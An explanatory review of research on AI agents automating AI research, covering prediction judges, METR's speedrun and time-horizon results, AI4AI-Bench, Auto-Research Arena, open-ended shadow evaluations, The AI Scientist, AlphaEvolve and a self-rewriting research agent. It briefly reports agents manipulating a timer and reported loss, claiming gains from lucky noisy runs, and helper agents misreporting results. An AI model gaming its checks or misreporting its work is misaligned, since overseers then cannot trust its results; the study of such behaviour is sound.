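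Each idea also ran only once, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained half was random variation that no judge could predict. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimated this variation for a different set of 1,173 experiments on language-model training and similar problems. It measured each prediction error relative to the typical change from one experiment to the next. Predicting that nothing would change gave an average error of 0.61. Repeating 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds put the lowest possible error at about 0.21. The best models' error was roughly halfway between the two. Error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, models will be 90% of the way from 0.61 to 0.21 by late 2030.

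### What an imperfect judge is worth

Suppose a model ranks ten ideas and a company runs only the top one. If predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, an idea whose prediction is z standard deviations above the average prediction has an expected result ρz standard deviations above the average result. Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 corresponds to a ρ of 0.7.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.7, the model's top-ranked idea has an expected result of 0.7 × 1.54, or about 1.08. A perfect judge would average 1.54 and a random pick 0, so the model captures 70% of the gain from picking the best idea. Kimi K3's correlation is 0.36, so its top pick averages only 0.55.

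Without a judge, the company could run several ideas chosen at random and keep the best. It would need four or five runs to match Opus 5.5's single pick, and about two to match Kimi K3's. A judge's pick also improves with more candidates. The best of 100 ideas averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so Opus 5.5's pick from 100 would average about 1.76, which is more than a perfect judge could get from ten. Ideas that are easy to generate are therefore more valuable when even a mediocre judge is available to sort them.

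Thinking for longer can also save experiments. At its lowest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.35, which would bring its pick from ten ideas down to about 0.91. Going from 0.91 to 1.08 takes more inference compute but no experiment compute. With 269 ideas, though, the improvement in R² is not quite certain to be real.

The Gaussian assumption matters most for rare, very large gains, such as the one from Brunborg's n-gram hints in the speedrun. If most progress comes from a few ideas like that, a judge's average accuracy on ordinary changes is a poor measure of its value, because a single mistake can throw away the idea that mattered. Opus 5.5 made large mistakes. In one case, GPT-6 Astra was asked for a harmful change to the dog-breed program and proposed making one penalty ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29σ, but the change brought a gain of 1.00σ.

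### When there is no score to predict

Many research decisions have no benchmark. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models share experienced researchers' preferences about such decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. One question was what research could help anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

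At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among revised judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

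Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 77% by comparing these verdicts with the scores of the two researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the verdicts 60% of the time. Almost all the others scored within the range of chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. Each figure has a margin of roughly ten points either way, so the models can't be reliably ranked. But Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

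One weakness of the models was that they focused on how well a proposal answered its question, even though their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, so a better prompt might close some of the gap with people.

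### Agreement with experts and agreement with results

Experts make a poor standard if they are often wrong. The researchers whom Wen and colleagues recruited did no better than chance, as a group, at predicting which published idea had worked. Scoring a model by its agreement with such experts would reward it for repeating their mistakes and penalise it for better judgement. The 77% on TASTE likewise measures how often researchers agree on pairs selected for clear preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see who was right.

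Baig and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that human judgement is the only standard available for the questions that are hardest to verify. Their recordings of the discussions lend this some support. About 23% of the disagreements arose from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and experiments could settle many of these. Another 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. No experiment could settle those, so an organisation that wants a model to make such choices for it has reason to check that the model shares its priorities. In a further 17%, one of the two researchers had misread the proposal.

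The gap between 82% on predicting the direction of a measured change and 60% on TASTE has several likely causes. One is how much information the model is given. In the test by Bansal and colleagues, it had a complete program, a score and the exact edit, and many people had written about the competitions involved. A TASTE proposal describes a whole project, often about AI systems that do not exist yet.

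The way the researchers collected the ideas probably widened the gap. Half of the ideas in the competition tasks came from models trying to do harm, so many cases were easy. Opus 4.6 had already filtered the TASTE proposals over several rounds, grading its own output and keeping the best, which removed most of the proposals that a model could recognise as weak. The remaining differences were largely ones that Opus 4.6 had missed, and other models may well miss them too. Models that score near chance on these pairs could still do much better on an unfiltered list.

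Models also have far more to learn from when results are measurable. GPT-4.1 improved from 52% to 77% by learning from thousands of published comparisons, and there is no similar record of which open-ended projects proved worthwhile. Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' preferences. Some models improved, but their explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

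Other benchmarks replace a panel's preferences with other proxies for success. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) use peer reviewers' opinions of whether the methods in 1,099 real proposals are sound. Those opinions can identify a flawed plan but don't measure whether a plan is important. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models roughly matched the broad directions the fields took but were far behind on specific approaches. This standard penalises good ideas that nobody else had, which are the ones a company would most want.

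METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that models are also improving on tasks whose results are hard to score, including designing evaluations and scoring arguments. Choosing which question to study may be a separate difficulty. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest ones designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. In machine learning, the tests with measured results don't cover that choice, because people decided what to improve and how to score it before any model made a prediction.

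## AI agents against human experts on research tasks with a score

Even when a model predicts well which idea will work, someone still has to write the code, run it and respond to the results. The most direct way to compare agents with people on this work is to give both the same starting program, the same hardware and a score to improve. METR did this in RE-Bench, released in November 2024, with seven machine-learning engineering tasks. One task was to make a GPU program run faster. Another was to use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one. A third was to build a language model without division or exponentiation, which standard networks use constantly.

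METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting program, and a score of 1 meant matching a strong solution prepared by the task's designers. The agents ran on models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. When each side had two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

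The agents' early lead came largely from speed. They could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, who might still have been learning the code after two hours. But extra time helped the agents much less than it helped the experts.

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents could reproduce improvements that people had already found. Their speedrunning benchmark has 19 tasks, and in each one an agent starts from one NanoGPT record and tries to match the next. The agent could also receive a hint about the next record's improvement, as pseudocode, a description in words or a short paper. The score was the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovered. For example, Muon brought the record down from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, so an agent that started from the older record and reached 28.15 minutes would have recovered half. Without hints, the agents recovered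 at most about a fifth of the speedup, and even with detailed hints they recovered less than half. The agents therefore struggled with implementation as well as ideas, often failing to build an improvement that had already been explained to them.

### The budget at which people become better value

RE-Bench compared agents with human experts given equal time. But an hour of an agent's work can cost far less than an hour of a researcher's, or far more if the agent uses dozens of GPUs. In July 2026, METR proposed comparing them at equal cost. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value up to that budget, after which the person is.

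METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, first estimating the cost of human progress. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which took about 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion. This gave about 10 hours per 1%, but the model had underestimated the hours the two contributors reported, and correcting for this raised the figure to about 16. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

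This figure hardly changed between early 2025 and April 2026, although one would expect each further 1% to be harder to find. The contributors said that their better tools and intuition had roughly offset having fewer ideas left to try.

The actual cost may well be higher, because one contributor estimated that he had spent another 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about the contest. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average time the two men reported per record. Including those hours would roughly double the cost of a 1% gain. METR also left out the contributors' GPU costs, but these were only $3,000 to $4,000 per person across all their records.

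METR then started six models from record 78, which dates from March 2026 and takes 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend about $10,000 over five days and had constant access to 32 H100 GPUs. METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times.

The re-runs showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no real improvement. Both had reported progress only because they kept the luckiest of many noisy results. This risk grows with the length of a search. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program. If they were all equally good and an agent measured each one once, the best measurement would still be about three standard deviations better than the average.

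The other four models had real gains and expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At METR's price, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a speedup of about 4%.

GPUs accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran many unnecessary experiments. A cheaper set-up would still not have raised the horizons much, because an agent's horizon cannot exceed what a person would spend to find the same improvement. At the price of human work assumed here, that limit is $3,750 for an agent that finds a total improvement of 1.5%, even if its run is free.

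However, the horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human labour. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% gain costs $1,000 of human labour, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The order of the two best models changes little, so METR's method is better for comparing models than for putting a dollar value on any of them.

The method also works best when progress comes in small, regular steps, as it did between January 2025 and April 2026, when no single record improved the time by more than 8%. In October 2026, Brunborg's n-gram hints made training six times as fast in one step. A fixed price per 1% cannot account for a jump that large, and a researcher who had spent months looking for it would have seemed like very poor value until they found it.

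### What the agents found

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed Opus 4.8's and GPT-5.5's changes and judged about 70% of them good enough to merge into the contest's code. The mergeable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading the training data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by giving the last stage of training a larger share of the steps, so the model reached the target about 60 steps sooner.

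The rejected changes were tailored too closely to this one target loss. In one, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer thought freezing parts of a network late in training was a reasonable technique but considered this version too brittle to keep.

Most of what the agents tried was less interesting than this. GPT-5.5's 650 variants were largely different combinations of a few settings, and the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Human contributors more often change the architecture or how the software uses the hardware, and other people can reuse those changes in their own models. But fewer big gains are left for anyone to find than a year earlier.

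### Why a second run finds less

Even if an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, running it ten times would not give ten times the gain. METR explains this with what it calls the apple-picking model, in which possible improvements are like apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches, leaving fewer apples for a second run. A person picks more slowly but can reach higher, and so keeps making progress after the agent has nearly stopped.

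Suppose an agent can achieve a total improvement of 2%, and gets half of the remaining improvement from each $1,000 it spends. The first $1,000 brings 1%, the second 0.5% and the third 0.25%. A person gains a steady 0.4% per $1,000, which is METR's figure. The agent's total stays ahead until both have spent about $4,800, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

A sensible company would switch from the agent to a person much sooner, after spending $2,000. By then the agent has gained 1.5%, and another $1,000 spent on it would bring a smaller gain than $1,000 of human labour. The same 1.5% would have cost $3,750 in human labour, so using the agent saves $1,750. METR proposes this saving as an alternative measure. It reflects an agent's economic value better than the horizon does, but it is harder to estimate from noisy runs.

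In the model, the effect of earlier work also depends on who did it. If people find easy and hard improvements alike, their past work makes further progress equally harder for people and agents. Past work by agents uses up specifically the improvements that other agents could find. Record 78 already contained some improvements by agents, including all of record 72, so METR expected its agents to improve it less than they would a program that only people had worked on.

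From the same starting point, Opus 4.8 gained 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 gained nothing. The newer models' gains kept growing as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, though ever more slowly. METR expects that agents' returns will at some point stop falling faster than people's, which would make agents better value at any budget. If that happened across all the work that goes into frontier models, it would count as automated AI research under many companies' definitions.

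### Time horizons

METR is better known for measuring how long a task a model can finish. To estimate this, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the probability of success on a task that takes people a time t is

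p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length t at which its probability of success is 50%. METR also reports the task length at which that probability is 80%, which is h/4 if β is 1.

Neither figure measures how long an agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

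The human times come from people who were new to the task. Someone who already knows a company's code would often need much less time, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Horizons on the mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. When METR first published the measure, the doubling time since 2019 was about seven months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

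The speed of this growth is better established than the length of any particular horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

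Such errors are plausible because long tasks are expensive to time. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its collection longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. By May it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable, which is why it needed the new tasks. METR also counts only successful human attempts. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its best people. This has not been tested, and it could affect the doubling time too.

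A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate as they get longer for people. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If so, a constant doubling time understates how much models have improved since their horizons passed half an hour.

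It is less certain that the growth extends beyond tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in several measures of AI capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models on such problems by reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with the length of task that models complete inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap may arise because Naam estimated the horizons by converting scores on a general capability index into METR's units. But work inside a company also depends on past conversations, unfamiliar code and goals that nobody has fully written down, most of which METR's tasks leave out.

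### Ahead on optimization, behind on judgement

METR's November tests also compared models with people directly. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. That looks very different from the July speedrun result, where the best agent made less than half the improvement that the same money would have bought in human work.

Newer models probably account for some of the difference, but the comparison also changed. In the speedrun, METR compared agents with specialists who had spent months on one small program, and the agents started from a version those specialists had already improved dozens of times. A skilled person new to a task has no such advantage. Both results would be consistent with agents now optimizing a new problem better than most professionals but adding little to a program that the best specialists have already improved many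 times.

Two other tasks depended more on judgement. In one, the models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, the models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models graded arguments worse than people did.

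Kinniment and colleagues do report improvement on tasks that are hard to score. The two findings are compatible, because the designs can improve every few months and still all fall short of what a researcher would want to use. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. The results also fit those of TASTE, in which models mostly failed to match researchers' choices between safety proposals.

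### How often agents change the way a model learns

Much of what METR's agents did in the speedrun was adjust settings. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how often agents change the training algorithm itself. It uses the code of ten research projects, each with a different kind of method. One project fine-tunes a model on worked examples, another makes a model forget selected information, and a third prunes a network, removing many of its weights to make it smaller.

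An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve a project's method. It can test its ideas with a quick approximate measure, but it cannot run the final evaluation. Chi and colleagues then run the finished code from scratch for up to 12 hours and compare the result with the original code's result under the same conditions.

All ten projects are scored on one scale, on which 0 is a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the original method and 1 is a perfect result. An agent that improves on the original method scores 0.1 plus 0.9 times the share of the distance between that method and a perfect result that it closes. Six models, most run at several levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, equivalent to closing about 7% of that distance. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 0.250. In 124 attempts (43%), the agent did worse than the original method or produced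 no usable model.

These scores look worse than they are. On the pruning project, a perfect score would require predicting every next word with certainty, which is impossible because ordinary text is not fully predictable. Chi and colleagues also did not test people on the projects, so nobody knows what a good researcher would score after four hours.

Success varied greatly between projects. In pruning, 27 of the 29 attempts beat the original method, but in fine-tuning a model to write code, only two clearly did. The original pruning method removes weights once and does nothing further, which left obvious room for improvement. The best agents retrained the network afterwards so that the remaining weights could compensate. This cut perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next word, from 53.4 to about 13.

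A separate language model sorted the changes in 263 of the submissions. In 141 of them, the agent had changed only how the method was run, such as how long it trained, the learning rate or which saved version to keep. In the other 122, or 46%, it had changed how the model learns, by altering the loss, the feedback, the update rule or the data. These 122 submissions averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

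Stronger models changed the algorithm more often, so the changes themselves may not have caused the higher scores. Between the lowest and highest reasoning-effort settings, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that extra effort mainly makes agents more likely to try an algorithmic change. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to automate the work, since a company can pay for more reasoning effort.

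Some changes to how a model learns, however, raise the score without producing a better algorithm. In one project, a model learns to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning, and the original method solves 17% of them. Five attempts reached 100%. In these, the agents generated large numbers of puzzles, worked out the best move in every position and trained the model to copy those moves. This works only when a program can already find the best move, in which case the model is unnecessary. A company could not use this method to train its next general model. Excluding this project shrinks the difference between the two groups of submissions to 0.182 against 0.128.

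*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison between adjusting settings and redesigning a program, because one of the methods it tested could only adjust settings. This was TPE, a statistical method that uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try. The others were six systems in which a language model proposes changes to the code. They all started from the same small program for training a language model, based on one by Karpathy. Each search had up to 100 experiments of at most ten minutes.

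A search worked on one of nine targets at a time, such as making the model smaller or training it with less text. A result counted only if the model still predicted text about as well as the original and stayed within limits on its use of other resources. The table gives the best results of the systems that ran on Claude Opus 5.

| Target | Original program | Adjusting settings only (TPE) | Best agent system |
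|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 13.2 |
| Training text (millions of tokens) | 399 | 388 | 152 |
| Training time (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 |
| Computation per token (millions of operations) | 239 | 100 | 52 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.37 |
| Time to generate text (milliseconds) | 465 | 231 | 50 |

Adjusting the settings reduced the amount of training text by only 3%, while the best agent system cut it by 62%. One of the agents' ideas for a smaller model was to pass the text through the same layer several times instead of using several different layers. They also let the network learn how strongly each pass should change the result. Researchers had recently published a very similar design.

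An earlier experiment with Karpathy's program had the opposite result. Chi and colleagues cite it as evidence that the agents' changes behaved much like a search over settings, and that TPE beat them. The only goal in that experiment was to lower the loss within a few minutes of training. When the goal is to halve a model's size or memory use without making it worse, changing settings alone can bring only limited gains. How often agents redesign an algorithm therefore depends on the goal as well as the model.

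The agents also had an easier starting point in the Arena than in METR's speedrun. Karpathy's program rewards only a lower loss, so there had been little reason to reduce memory use or the time needed to generate text. Large reductions in either are less impressive than a 1% gain on a program that dozens of people have already optimized. The Arena has no human contestants. It also tests each change with a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences between systems may be luck.

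More elaborate search methods did not reliably improve results. One simple system keeps a single program, tries one change at a time and accepts it if the result improves. It came second overall with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several systems that coordinate many agents or maintain a tree of hypotheses.

### What a score leaves out

An agent can get a high score by remembering known improvements. In some earlier runs, which METR started from a November 2024 speedrun record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that a contestant had introduced in the next records. METR did not count those runs as evidence. It chose record 78 for the main experiment partly because none of the models showed any knowledge of later records. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun. If they do, the results would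 overstate how well the agents can improve an unfamiliar program.

Agents may also raise the score without doing the task. In early versions of METR's experiment, they tried to manipulate the timer and the reported loss. METR moved both into files the agents could not edit and added a check that the network had not been trained before the clock started. Each fix depended on somebody noticing the trick. In real research, the measure of success is often new, so nobody has had the chance to find its loopholes.

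Inexpensive tests also helped the agents. GPT-5.5 could try 650 variants of the speedrun program, but METR points out that judging a pretraining method on a frontier model may take millions of dollars of training. Even at $1 million each, 650 tests would cost $650 million. Agents' skill at rapid trial and error should be most useful in the parts of frontier research that allow quick tests, including post-training and making finished models run more efficiently. For pretraining, companies rely on small experiments and hope that the results carry over to frontier models.

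Limited evidence suggests that agents' discoveries carry over. Chen and colleagues gave the ideas from the Arena's ten-minute runs to a new search, which combined and modified them, and then trained the resulting model for an hour. With the same amount of computation, it reached a loss of 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program. The gains therefore persisted when training time increased sixfold, though an hour of training is still far from frontier scale. The speedrun's maintainer, however, thought most of the agents' changes to that program would be of little help with other models.

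As in the prediction tests, people had chosen the problem and the score beforehand. METR acknowledges that many parts of AI research do not consist of improving an existing number. Even in the speedrun, where the goal is fixed, people often have to find their own questions. One contributor told METR that he spent about 20 hours looking at the validation text and how the network's attention heads behaved before he had a hypothesis worth testing. He then spent three to five hours on tuning and improved the record by 0.7%.

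## Open-ended research projects and discoveries put to use

A researcher who starts a new project usually has a question but no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents in this position using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the paper's original authors grade the result as conference reviewers would. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

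One project was about the personas that language models adopt and how precisely people can control them. The other was to design a detector for changes in the character of the data reaching a certain kind of prediction model. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, GPU credits, access to the open web and $3,000 to spend on the model. It could also ask for reviews of its drafts from a second agent and three outside reviewing tools.

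The authors rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The scores were low even though the agents repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote literature reviews that impressed the graders. Before the runs, nine of the eleven study collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The agents' opening hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the ones the authors had started with.

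The agents went wrong after early experiments gave disappointing results. The persona agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The detector agent tested six approaches on data with artificial changes and ruled them all out within fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left, it concluded that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper arguing this. The author who graded the paper called that inference "a huge leap".

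The agents' own reviewer gave them good criticism. It never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. But it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified their papers. Kirgis and colleagues found no faked results in the final papers, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a helper agent misreported something.

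### Whether a different model or better software would help

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset that had changed in the real world, but its experiments were again too small and it again contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused.

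Some outside experts thought that software with tighter controls around the model would fix part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news story. Such controls seem likely to help with page limits and unspent budgets, but less likely to stop a model from abandoning a promising idea after one weak experiment. After some pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 rewrite the software to prevent the failures they had seen, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't fix the main problems. Removing the deadline does not seem to be enough either. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which gave agents open follow-up problems from 15 published papers with no time limit, reports that in early experiments the agents often stopped without a complete submission.

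Two projects are a very small sample, since agents that could succeed at half of all such projects would still fail both a quarter of the time. The graders knew that AI agents had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. Because the agents had to submit a paper, they could not just report that they had made no progress, and this may have contributed to the negative result.

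Even so, the low grades are based on specific defects that other experts can check, and the same defects appeared with a second model. The study is good evidence that mid-2026 agents could not be relied on for this kind of project, but it can't be used to estimate a success rate. It also doesn't show how much of the work at an AI company resembles these projects and how much consists of improving a known metric.

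### The AI Scientist and its reviewer

The best-known attempt to automate a whole research project is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works in four phases. It first collects ideas in a field that a person has chosen and discards any that are too close to published papers.

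It then runs experiments as a branching search. Each branch is a version of the code that may run for up to an hour, and the system either repairs a broken version or tries to improve a working one. It first gets a basic version running, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. In the third phase it writes the paper, and in the fourth an automated reviewer grades it. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15.

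The reviewer is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, that writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Yamada and colleagues tested it on papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%. The figure for people is also 66%, from an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers.

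The two kinds of reviewer make opposite mistakes, however:

| | Automated reviewer | Human committee |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers that it would accept | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers that it would reject | 17% | 52% |

A lenient reviewer is a poor filter when good papers are rare. If 5 of every 100 machine-written papers deserved acceptance, an automated reviewer with these error rates would accept about 4 of them, along with 49 of the other 95. Its verdicts also don't show whether a finding is true or useful, because its standard is what a conference decided. Kirgis and colleagues point out that about half of the papers NeurIPS accepts would be rejected if the conference ran its review again.

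Yamada and colleagues also submitted three machine-written papers to real reviewers at an ICLR workshop in 2025, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

That workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three ordinary submissions each had an independent 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, and on average about two would. One acceptance out of three therefore shows that the system can produce a paper a workshop will accept, but not that it is as good as the average person who submits one. The team had also picked the most promising outputs by hand at every stage, and judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

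The models in that pipeline, such as Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The automated reviewer gave steadily higher grades to papers produced with more recently released models. But the 2026 agents that failed the shadow evaluations had much stronger models and far more time, so better models alone were still not enough to produce a main-conference paper.

### A faster kernel for training Gemini

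Discoveries that companies have put to use offer firmer evidence than papers do, because someone has measured the benefit. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs an evolutionary search over programs (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). A language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator written by the user scores the new versions.

One of its targets was a kernel, a small program that does one basic operation on a chip. This one multiplied large matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the work into pieces. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the kernel became 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The two figures imply that the kernel had taken up a share f of the training time, where

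f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01,

which makes f about 5%. Engineers can check such a change quickly. The new kernel has to give the same products as the old one, and a clock shows how much time it saves on the real hardware. Nobody has to guess whether a gain on a small model will carry over to a large one.

AlphaEvolve has had other successes of this kind. A better way to schedule jobs recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, according to Google Cloud. The payments company Klarna doubled the speed at which it trains a model, according to daily.dev's summary of a later DeepMind update. Klarna's gain is hard to interpret without knowing how well the company had tuned its code beforehand. The 1% gain at Google is more impressive because expert engineers had already worked on the code.

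AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped train their successors. VentureBeat described this as improving the systems that power it. But the new kernel does the same arithmetic as the old one, so it makes the next Gemini cheaper to train without making it better at research. Google could spend the savings on more training, but they are small. If training efficiency doubles every eight months, as Epoch AI estimates, a 1% saving equals three or four days of ordinary progress. DeepMind also says AlphaEvolve cuts the work of optimizing a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. That could matter more over time, since engineers can improve many kernels that were not worth weeks of their attention.

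### An agent that rewrites a research agent

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, tries to improve the research agent instead of the model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits a program to raise a score on tasks such as training a model or solving a programming-contest puzzle. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the first agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the inner agent then scores higher on hidden data with the same budget as before.

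The rewrites changed only the harness, which is the code that surrounds a language model and controls what the agent tries next and what it keeps in memory. The models stayed the same, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own product, which people had developed over two years. The winning grade is the highest of many noisy ones, so it probably slightly overstates how good the new agent is. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the new agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, and it matched or beat the human-built agent on all of them. One benchmark, which involved making a physics-based weather model's forecasts more accurate, was unlike any of the selection tasks.

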